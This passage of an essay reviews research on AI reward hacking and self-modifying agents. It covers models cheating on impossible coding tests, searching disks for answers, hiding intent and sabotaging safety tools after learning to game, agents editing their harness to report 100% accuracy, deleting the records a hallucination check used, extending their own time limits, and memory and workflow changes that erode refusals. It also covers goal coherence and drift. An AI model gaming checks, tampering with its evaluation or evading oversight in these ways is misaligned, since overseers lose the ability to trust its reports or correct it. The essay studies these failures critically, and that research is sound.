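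Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, also argues that gaming is a learned shortcut. He gave recent models hard problems from three large software projects, with no network access and every trace of the later, corrected code removed. Nearly all of them looked for the answer anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. They searched the project's history, then its raw storage, and some went on to search the whole disk. This is what one would expect from models trained in environments where they could often find the answer. However, a calculating model wouldn't have known that the answers had been removed either, so it might well have searched too. Gui's count may also be a little high, since it includes commands an honest programmer might use, such as listing the installed libraries.

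Gui found more gaming on difficult problems, as expected from the arithmetic of training, but Zhong and colleagues found more on tasks whose original versions were easy. The two studies' tasks may have required different kinds of cheating. A model that is stuck can look for somebody else's answer without understanding the problem, but to satisfy a contradictory test in a large project, it first has to work out how the code is organised.

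Some of the evidence that models calculate when they game tests comes from what they write while they work. Rogero quotes OpenAI models in training that noticed a test checked very little, worked out how to satisfy it without doing the task, and concluded "Let's hack." In a benchmark by the researcher Kunvar Thaman, 72% of gaming episodes included an explicit rationale. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes experiments with clues that a model could use only by reasoning in writing, and the writing almost always revealed that the model was using the clue. Exploits with many steps are probably similar, so the reasoning written during them likely affects what the model does, though some written rationales could be habits that have little to do with what the model does next.

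*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a model follows a fixed habit or pursues what it believes the grader wants. According to Rogero's summary, the researchers used extra training to give versions of o3 different beliefs about what users, developers and the grading algorithm prefer, then looked at what the model did when these preferences conflicted. A fixed habit should be much the same whatever the model believes about the grader. o3 strongly favoured what it believed the grader wanted, and increasingly so as its original training progressed.

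Training appears to give the models a tendency to pursue a high score, which is strongest on tasks like those they trained on. The more capable models also appear to plan within a task how to achieve that score. This requires some depth of search, but not a goal that lasts beyond the task.

### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Thorstad argues that understanding human purposes makes a system much less likely to exploit a careless instruction. If this is right, most gaming should come from misunderstanding, and clearer instructions should stop most of it. In the table below, the earlier rate is for looser instructions, except in the last two rows, where the instructions were already strict.

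| Model and task | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 runs | "Please do not cheat" | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-5, short problems with contradictory tests | Stop and report flawed tests | 92% | 1% |
| o3, short problems with contradictory tests | Stop and report flawed tests | Over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, repairs with contradictory tests | Stricter instructions | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, repairs with contradictory tests | Stricter instructions | 55% | 50% |
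| GPT-5, repairs with contradictory tests | A way to hand the task to a human | 54% | 9% |
| o3, repairs with contradictory tests | A way to hand the task to a human | 49% | 12% |

Thorstad could point to GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1%. The looser instructions had told it to implement the function and, in one version, to pass all the tests, which nobody can do honestly when the tests contradict each other. Much of what looked like cheating there may have been a guess about which instruction mattered more. The last two rows also reveal something about the main experiment, which told models to stop if they found a flawed test but kept sending them back to try again. Once they had a real way out, the OpenAI models usually took it. (Claude Opus 4.1 benefited much less.)

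The cheating on repair tasks is harder to explain away. Under strict instructions, GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the repair tasks with contradictory tests, and it cheated on one in eleven even when given a way out. METR concluded that the models it had studied knew that users didn't want them to cheat, and cheated anyway. A small replication of METR's work on o3, published by the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, suggests that warning of a penalty can reduce cheating more than a clear instruction does. Telling o3 explicitly that it had to train its own solution and couldn't copy an existing one made no difference, and it cheated in all ten runs. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification, which added a penalty but no new information about what the user wanted, cut this to three runs out of ten.

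Researchers therefore have to measure understanding and compliance separately, by asking a model what the rule is and then watching what it does when breaking the rule is rewarded. Khursheed and colleagues came close to doing this. Before rewarding gpt-oss-20b for gaming, they trained versions of it on a short constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. The models learned the constitution well enough to cite it as the reason for their choices. But they cheated on the impossible repairs about as often as the original model did, and once training rewarded gaming, they learned to game the short problems too. Continuing to reward the constitution during that training didn't reduce the gaming. Automatic monitors also caught fewer of these models' hacks than of the original model's.

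The constitution had some effect. On written tasks unlike the coding environments, the models still gamed less than the original model did after the same training. Their rule against gaming seems to have held better on tasks where training had not rewarded breaking it.

Another experiment by Khursheed and colleagues bears on Thorstad's view that extreme harm is different from petty cheating. They rewarded the models for answering dangerous requests reworded as mathematics problems. Halfway through training, the original model's rate of harmful answers had risen from 8% to 82%. The models with a constitution had reached 60% by then, but ended at about the same rate as the original. These models reasoned that their rules didn't cover the request before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. One such argument was that a home-made blade was "just a small weapon".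 A model can therefore use its knowledge of a rule to argue for an exception. But the researchers deliberately rewarded harm in a small model, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would make a model anywhere near as harmful.

### From narrow gaming to wider misbehaviour

Several experiments have found that a model that learns to game coding tests can also become worse in ways unrelated to tests.

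In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on about a thousand examples of harmless gaming, in short tasks whose instructions revealed how the answer would be marked. In one, a thank-you note earned points for each phrase like "grateful", and the sample answer was crammed with them. The trained models then gamed new kinds of task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also began to give some harmful answers unrelated to any score, and to resist being shut down in test scenarios, though most of its answers remained ordinary. A weakness of the study is that the models imitated written examples rather than discovering tricks themselves, so they may have learned to play a certain kind of character.

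In a November 2025 study, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model on real programming tasks from the development of its own models. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the researchers first gave the pretrained model hints about how to manipulate the scoring. Once the model had learned to game the tasks, it also hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety tools. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that it hid dangerous intent 70% of the time, but that is a newspaper's headline figure for one experimental model. According to Rogero, later training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

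Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result in a different company's model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 of the impossible coding problems, with hints about two easy hacks, until it hacked nearly every time. As a control, they ran the same training with the loopholes closed. They then tested the models in staged scenarios, such as one where a model could blackmail someone to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it. Misbehaviour rose at about the time the model began hacking, with no such rise in runs where it never learned to hack. So the hacking, and not just the extra training, seems to be responsible.

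The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Jose and Stastny average ten measures, most of them ratings that another language model gives to conversations it has staged. Five runs that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on this average. These scores are useful for comparing models trained in different ways, but they aren't the probability that a model would do harm in use.

A single change to the training prompt can largely prevent gaming from leading to wider misbehaviour. If the prompt tells the model that gaming is acceptable in this case, the model still learns to game, but in Jose and Stastny's experiment it scored about the same on misbehaviour as models that had never learned to game. Anthropic had found this earlier, and also found that strict warnings against gaming made wider misbehaviour more likely in a model that gamed anyway. Both results suggest that the wider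 misbehaviour comes from how the model interprets its gaming, and that a model that games against orders learns to be the sort of system that defies orders. A better grasp of human norms makes this kind of failure possible. The boat-racing agent couldn't have failed in this way, because it had no concept of an order or of bad behaviour.

Permission isn't a dependable remedy, though. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny tried to give permission in advance by training the model on some 56,000 invented documents that presented gaming as a helpful way to find flaws. The model came to speak well of gaming and defended it in debate. After it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than any of the runs without the documents. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conditional misalignment*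 that common remedies can leave the wider misbehaviour in place but hidden until something in the context triggers it.

### What tests can't show about ordinary use

Every cheating rate above depends on an opportunity to cheat that somebody built or left open. The 54% rate was measured on impossible tasks, and most tasks people set are possible, so it doesn't mean a model cheats on half its work. The 1–2% rate for o3 across METR's whole evaluation is closer to a general rate, but METR's tasks are also unlike most people's requests, and they are scored automatically, which most requests aren't.

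Rogero describes a 2026 study by the research group Transluce, which examined real coding sessions for cases where the model overstated what it had achieved or weakened the checks on its work. Both behaviours were common, and nearly 2% of sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. At that rate, a company running a thousand sessions a day would find such cases in nearly twenty of them.

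A score can also be misleading when the model hasn't obviously cheated. In 2025, METR ran an AI agent on a few real software tasks and found that its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed human review. Training on those tests alone would often have rewarded code that reviewers would reject.

Tests can also fail to reveal serious misbehaviour. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its evaluation environment, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. In 2026, after its models were involved in real security incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for those behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, similar to the tasks in ImpossibleBench.

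## Experiments on systems that can change their own rules

When a model edits a test to pass one task, the damage is usually limited to that task, but editing a rule that governs its later work affects every later task. This kind of rule rewriting requires three things, none of which is a desire for freedom or power. First, the system must be able to alter something that governs it, such as a settings file, a stored memory or, for some agents in public use, a file describing their own personality. Second, it needs a source of variation, either random mutation or a language model's suggestions. Third, some feedback must preserve the changes that raise the score.

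### One cycle

Many recent self-improving systems leave the language model alone and change its harness, the code around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. Suppose an agent repairs faulty software, and its harness also contains the code that saves its test results. One cycle might go like this:

1. The agent reads the logs of its recent failures and proposes an improvement, a better tool for searching files.
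2. It writes the improvement into its own harness. Among two hundred useful lines are two that replace the measured accuracy with 100% just before the program saves it.
3. A surrounding loop runs the new version on a set of tasks. It solves 42% of them, and the old version solved 40%.
4. The loop reads the saved figure, 100%, and keeps the new version.
5. The new version becomes the parent of the next one, which inherits both the search tool and the two lines.

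A two-line edit can make every later descendant score 100%, so that the scores no longer distinguish improvements from mistakes. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) use an edit like this as their illustration in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through a population of programs.

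The two lines are a direct edit, because they change the measurement itself. A change can also weaken a constraint as a side effect, without editing it. For example, an agent that fills its memory with advice on finishing every job may become less likely to follow its instructions to refuse dangerous requests, even though those instructions are unchanged. An inspector can look for direct edits by comparing the old and new files, but usually has to test the system's behaviour to find side effects.

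### Direct edits to a reward, a time limit and a check

In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an early experiment on reward tampering, in which a system alters the process that computes its reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, which it had never had in training. It edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also hid the edit. A model without the earlier training never edited the code in 100,000 trials. The researchers had designed the tasks to lead towards tampering, so the result shows that a model can progress from mild gaming to changing its own reward, but not how often this would happen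 in ordinary training.

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a Sakana AI program that invented machine-learning experiments, ran them and wrote them up as papers. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the program sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such incidents, reports a change from two hours to four. In another run, the program wrote code that kept relaunching itself until somebody stopped it by hand, and in a third it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Those two incidents look like ordinary bugs, but extending the time limit meant directly editing a constraint.

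The program wasn't especially capable. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) found that coding errors prevented it from carrying out five of twelve ideas. The kind of behaviour that made it troublesome could also be helpful. Its developers had forgotten to create a folder for the results of one set of experiments, and the program found and fixed this error in every run that produced a paper. A missing folder and a time limit both stop an experiment from finishing, and a program that has learned to remove obstacles may treat them the same way.

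The Darwin Gödel Machine is a more successful system. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own code but leaves its underlying language model unchanged. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues used test scores instead (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025). Their loop keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants. The parent then reads its own test logs, proposes a feature and adds it to its code.

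After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, had risen from 20% to 50%. Progress soon slowed in a comparison run where the agent making the changes stayed the same. The best agent also did much better than the original when the researchers gave both a different language model, which gaming the benchmark alone is unlikely to explain.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using the system to reduce one kind of hallucination, in which an agent falsely claims to have used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the records that the check relied on, although its instructions explicitly told it to leave them alone. This was a direct edit to a means of oversight. The researchers found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents from their main experiments. They ran everything in isolation and kept a record of each version's changes, so a person could trace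 an edit like this one.

### Safety lost as a side effect

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give the name "misevolution" to self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. They describe an agent that updates itself after each task:

$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i), \qquad \theta = (M, \mathit{mem}, T, W)$$

Here *θ* is everything about the agent that can change: its language model *M*, its memory, its tools *T* and its workflow *W* (the order of its steps and how it combines their results). After task *i*, the update rule *f* takes the record of what the agent did, *τ*, and the feedback, *r*, and produces the next version of *θ*. Designers choose *f* to improve performance, so if the feedback doesn't measure safety, nothing in this process preserves it.

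The researchers tested the first route, the model, using Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems and trains itself by solving them. Every model they tested was less safe afterwards, and safety declined gradually in the two they tracked over 200 training steps. The invented problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Some of the models were base models, which had less safety to lose because they hadn't had the later training that usually teaches a model to refuse. But SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, refused harmful instructions and avoided fraudulent websites before it trained itself, and stopped doing both afterwards.

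The next table covers memory and workflow. The repairs were short added instructions, such as a reminder that memories are for reference only.

| Test | Before | After self-change | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refuses to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: writes it successfully | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory: acts against the interests of users or owners | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
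| Workflow: refuses to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: writes it successfully | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The first two rows concern a coding agent that had spent three rounds solving software problems and writing down lessons. The researchers then asked it for malicious code, with and without those lessons. They did not test another long block of coding advice, which might have had some of the same effect.

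For the third row, Shao and colleagues gave seven models records of past cases and the ratings each had received. In one example, a medical assistant whose soothing replies had been rated highly told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote the 40 sets of records by hand and put a misleading pattern in each. The 71.8% therefore measures how readily models follow a misleading pattern, and is little evidence of how often a real memory would contain one.

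A simulation of 100 customer-service rounds is closer to the natural process. The agent behaved safely for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating for it, and came to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed.

AFlow, a system that searches for the best-scoring arrangement of steps, settled on a harmless-looking workflow with three independent attempts at each problem and a final step to pick the best. The final step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful when the request was for malicious code.

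The tool experiments show less about change because they have no earlier measurement to compare with. In 25 cases, agents wrote a tool for a harmless job and could then reuse it in a riskier one. The result was unsafe 65.5% of the time, averaged over eight models. This shows that the agents wrote and reused insecure tools, but not that they had become worse. In another test, agents decided whether to adopt public software containing hidden malicious code. The best of six models refused it only 7.3% of the time, and an instruction to consider safety first raised this to 69%.

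None of these agents edited a rule about safety, so all the losses were side effects. Shao and colleagues hypothesise that safety training is shallow and wears away easily, that agents trust their own experience and outside material too much, and that practice at completing tasks makes them less cautious. Their repairs helped, but where they had measured the original level of safety, the repairs didn't restore it. In the Absolute Zero case, extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

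### An audit of published runs

Wang and colleagues looked for direct edits in the published records of five systems. They first tested several language models as auditors by planting pairs of edits in real changes, one that tampered with the harness and one that did a similar job without tampering. They then had GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, audit the real records.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Average findings in the final best agent |
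|---|---|---|
| ADAS, which designs agents automatically | 84.6% | Records incomplete |
| HyperAgents, which can also rewrite how it proposes changes | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne, which does research but doesn't rewrite its harness | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

These rates may be much too high. Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of the planted honest edits, and at that rate a change with ten edits would have about a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. Ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms than the planted ones, which closely resembled tampering. (Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering.) The definition of tampering is also broad. It covers results stored under the wrong source and tests missing from a set, regardless of purpose or whether the score went up, so many findings could be ordinary bugs.

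The audit is more useful for showing how long such edits last. In the two systems with long runs, HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, edits flagged from the first ten rounds were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds. Selection had not removed them, but it may not remove harmless clutter either.

AFlow had the cleanest record of the five, but its workflow lost most of its refusals in Shao and colleagues' experiment. The workflow would probably have passed an audit of edits, since each of its steps was reasonable.

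### Which rules people can lock

The main counterargument is that protected files and permissions remove the problem. Lenat eventually protected a layer of Eurisko's code for the same reason. The AI Scientist couldn't have extended a time limit that another program enforced from outside, and its developers recommend strict isolation. Some restrictions also seem to hinder improvement very little. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved a great deal even though it couldn't edit its archive or the procedure for choosing parents.

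Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), at the company Weco AI, report a fuller test in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. A fixed agent repeatedly rewrote the code of a research agent, including the parts that determined how it searched, what it remembered and which answer it submitted. A rewrite was kept only if it did better on data withheld from the research agent. After eight days and seven accepted rewrites, the research agent matched or beat one that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

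Gaming also fell. On programming tasks outside the selection process, the share of cases where a measured speed-up didn't carry over to realistic use dropped from 55% to 32% (from about 21 of 38 cases to 12). This is one run, and the researchers can't say which rewrites were responsible, but it is decent evidence that self-modification doesn't have to increase gaming. In contrast, an earlier study, which *SpecBench* (2026) includes as an appendix, found that when agents kept improving a program against an easily computed proxy, the rate of gaming rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. A hidden grader may account for some of the difference, though neither study was designed to test that.

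The accepted changes in the final agent included a patch that stopped one task's scoring script from crashing whenever a single test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the broken evaluation rather than exploiting it. But the crash was presumably lowering the agent's score, so selection for a high score would have favoured the repair anyway. And if the agent's code could repair part of the evaluation, it could presumably have damaged it too, so the evaluation was not fully locked.

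A locked file can also depend on something that isn't locked. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to evolve programs, and one of its users reports in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) that an evolved program created a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. A scoring file that relies on the length of such a list would then give the wrong answer, even though nobody had edited the file. The loop in *Harmony Harness* (2026) restores its scoring files after every edit, which undoes any tampering with them. Even so, a version of the loop that could read the grader's raw error messages gamed the benchmark by writing the benchmark's typical crashes into the agent's code.

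How much a lock costs depends on what it covers.

| What people lock | Cost to self-improvement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on time, storage and network access | Little | Anything that fits within the limits |
| Scoring code, hidden tests and logs | Little, while the tests remain a good measure | Gaming through feedback, or through terms the agent can redefine |
| The rule for choosing which version survives | Possibly a slower search | Selection for a flawed score |
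| The language model | No self-training | Memory and workflow can still weaken refusals |
| Memory, tools and workflow as well | Most of the improvement | Mainly faults that were there from the start |

The reply fails for the last two rows. In Shao and colleagues' memory and workflow experiments, refusals fell even though the language models didn't change. Locking the remaining parts would prevent that, but the agent can't learn anything unless those parts change.

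Agents eventually outgrow a fixed grader's tests. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) therefore lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but accepts a new evaluator only after comparing it with known correct answers that no evaluator controls.

Another option is to let the parts change but test the agent's behaviour before each change takes effect. Shao and colleagues recommend this, along with a way to restore the last safe version. It suits side effects better than file permissions do, though the safety test becomes another score that can be gamed, as the hallucination check was. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no automatic gate for approving or rejecting changes can always give a verdict and judge every possible change correctly. Roughly, a proposed program can contain a copy of the gate, use it to predict the verdict, and then behave badly if approved and well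 if rejected. A gate that always gives a verdict must therefore either approve a bad program or reject a good one. Only approving a bad program is dangerous, so a strict gate can stay safe by rejecting more good changes. The theorem concerns the worst possible proposal and doesn't establish that ordinary ones behave this way.

Timing is also a problem. In the customer-service simulation, the researchers tested the agent every ten rounds, and it went wrong between two tests. To catch the change before it affected the next customer, a gate would have needed to test the agent after every conversation and include refunds in its tests.

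## Experiments on whether AI systems hold one goal

Safety tests are most informative about agents that behave the same way every time, and an agent with one stable goal is more likely to behave that way. The classic argument for catastrophe also assumes that an AI has a stable goal, an assumption the coherence argument only weakly supports. Researchers have looked for stable goals by giving models the same task many times, making agents work for longer, and changing their surroundings.

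### The same task many times

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that fails a task tends to fail in the same way each time. They split the error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

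Suppose the right answer is 10 and four models each answer four times.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Squared error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 9, 11, 9, 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two models have the same error for different reasons. The first always misses by the same amount in the same direction, as a system pursuing the wrong goal might. The second is right on average but wrong on every attempt. The last model is far more accurate than the second but just as incoherent, because incoherence is a share of the error and doesn't depend on the error's size.

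Hägele and colleagues adapted this formula to multiple-choice questions and to code, where they recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all well behind the best models of 2026. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs from SWE-bench, and questionnaires asking, for example, whether the model would accept being switched off. Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

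The researchers' firmest finding is that models made more incoherent errors the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

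The effect of model size is less clear. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on every group of general-knowledge questions. Their remaining errors were also less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, and as size increased, bias fell much more than variance. They take this to mean that a growing model learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably. That reading is doubtful, because a tiny network's bias may come from poor arithmetic rather than a wrong goal.

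Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. For example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They don't extend this expectation to reward hacking, because the tasks they tested had clear and mostly sound targets. A badly chosen reward adds a bias that better training won't remove. They conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention.

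### Criticisms of the measure

Critics replied that this measure doesn't capture incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything has an incoherence of 0. A strong poker player has to vary her play, and the measure could count that variation as incoherence. Hägele and colleagues accepted that the word had caused confusion and now call the quantity "error-incoherence".

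The measure's most important gap for safety is that it can't show whether the model pursued one goal within each attempt, because it only compares separate attempts. An agent that picked a different harmful goal every morning and pursued it competently until evening would count as highly incoherent.

The results are still somewhat relevant to the classic argument, because a capable system with one fixed wrong goal should usually fail in the same direction. Scattered errors are therefore evidence against such a goal. But this evidence is weak if the system has a reason to hide its goal during tests, because its only mistakes would then be unintentional, and those could easily be scattered.

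A second criticism is that longer reasoning may only be a sign of harder questions. Comparing attempts at the same question removes part of this problem, but not all of it, because a question may have one plausible short argument and many plausible long ones that lead to different answers. Any reasoner's long attempts would then give more varied answers, even if reasoning for longer did not itself reduce consistency. A better test is to change the length deliberately. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning is therefore associated with inconsistent errors, but there is little reason to think that it causes them.

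The measure also combines failures with different causes. An agent may forget an instruction it received early in a long job, fail to look up something it could easily have checked, or have all the relevant information and give the wrong weight to what matters. One critic suggested rerunning failed attempts, first with the instruction repeated just before the decision and then with an explicit way to ask for more information. Any failure that remained after both changes would be a fault in the model's values. The critic expected forgetting to explain most of the incoherence but had no data.

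### A survey of intelligence and coherence

The phrase "hot mess" comes from an earlier essay by one of the paper's researchers (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023). He recruited 14 scientists he knew for a survey. Some of them listed 60 animals, famous people, organisations and machine-learning models. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Among living creatures, among organisations and among machine-learning models, those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. *The Hot Mess of AI* reuses this survey as part of its evidence about size, so the two works don't support each other independently.

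Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot experiment and acknowledges that the raters were few, had similar backgrounds and disagreed wildly about coherence. The question may have caused some of this disagreement, because it asked both how well a single fixed utility function explained the entity's behaviour and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A person with a dozen interests that fit together well would score badly on the first measure and well on the second. The raters may also have found intelligent creatures incoherent because they couldn't work out what those creatures were trying to do. For example, a crow could be as consistent as a sea anemone but harder to understand.

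Even if the survey is right, a less coherent system isn't necessarily less dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. On that rule, a system with a capability of 20 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 18, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only half has an effectiveness of 50. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub argues that it is more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its environment. This seems right, and it matters for bounded systems in general because people can give a great deal of influence to a system that is neither very intelligent nor very consistent.

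### Evidence of stable preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. The models had to choose one. The researchers asked each question in both orders and several times over, then fitted a model in which every outcome has an average utility *μ* and a spread *σ*:

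$$P = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here *P* is the probability that the language model chooses outcome *x* over outcome *y*. *d* is the difference between their average utilities, scaled by their spreads, and *Φ* converts *d* into a probability using the bell curve. If *x*'s average utility is 1 higher than *y*'s, and each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

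Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one that kept the agent paying to move its server. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time.

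Some of the fitted values are disturbing. The estimates imply that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference when asked directly. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, which resembles the goal preservation in the classic argument. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show the models actively resist changes to their values. Larger models were also more averse to gaining power by force.

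This does not prove that the models have one goal. A forced choice produces an answer even when the model has no preference. Asking in both orders cancels a bias towards the first option but hides how much the answer depends on the order. For example, if a model always picks the first option, the method treats it as indifferent between the two. Most of the evidence is also what models say about imaginary events, and a model trained on a great deal of human opinion could rank those events consistently without ever acting on the ranking.

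One of the paper's own results also counts against a stable goal. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum later, and found that GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve. They emphasise that such a curve gives considerable weight to the distant future. But economists use hyperbolic discounting as a standard example of inconsistency over time. Suppose an agent divides every sum by 1 plus the number of months it has to wait. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month, which it values at $750. If both payments are a year further away, it values them at about $77 and $107, so it plans to wait for the larger one. A year later, it takes the $1,000 instead. GPT-4o would do the same if it applied such a curve afresh at each date.

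The two papers' findings are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues judged the fitted utilities by how well they predicted each model's more common choice, so a model that chose the parrot 60% of the time could fit perfectly. If the parrot were the right answer to a test, the same model would make scattered errors. Large models seem to have fairly orderly preferences on average, but the classic argument requires something much stronger, a system that acts on the same preferences throughout a long and difficult plan.

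### Longer runs

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether language-model agents keep to an instruction over a long run. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No investment served both goals. The researchers measured what the agents bought and sold because a model's account of its own motives may be inaccurate.

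In one experiment, AI agents invested money with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. They received 30 rounds of news and emails that favoured the other goal but did not tell them to adopt it. The drift score was the drop in the share of money that went to companies matching the assigned goal, so an agent that invested 80% correctly without this pressure and 60% with it scored 0.2. All four models drifted. When the instructions merely stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal. Telling the agents that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

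In a harder experiment, the instructions gave reducing emissions as the real goal but told the agent to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to notice this and switch goals. The agents drifted more when the first phase was longer. GPT-4o mini, the weakest at this, drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 rounds, by which time it had processed over 90,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). In 240 runs with a switch, it never invested new money in the wrong companies.

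Agents drifted more often by failing to act than by taking wrong actions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, mostly bought the right shares after the switch but failed to sell the polluting ones it already owned, despite instructions to sell them. This kind of drift is easy to miss because a supervisor won't see it in a list of the agent's recent purchases.

Arike and colleagues then tried to find the cause of the drift. They replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was mostly much lower, so the distance from the original instructions doesn't explain it. They also kept the messages the agent had received but replaced its own replies with nonsense. Drift increased with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their past behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, since most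 of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

If copying is the main cause, an agent can appear to adopt a new goal without valuing it. On this account, it bought oil shares for 32 rounds because it was told to, and it keeps buying them because its record is full of those purchases. An intermediate aim has become permanent, as people fear will happen with advanced agents, but the agent didn't need to weigh ends and means. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini for its goal at the end of the hardest runs, it usually named the wrong one.

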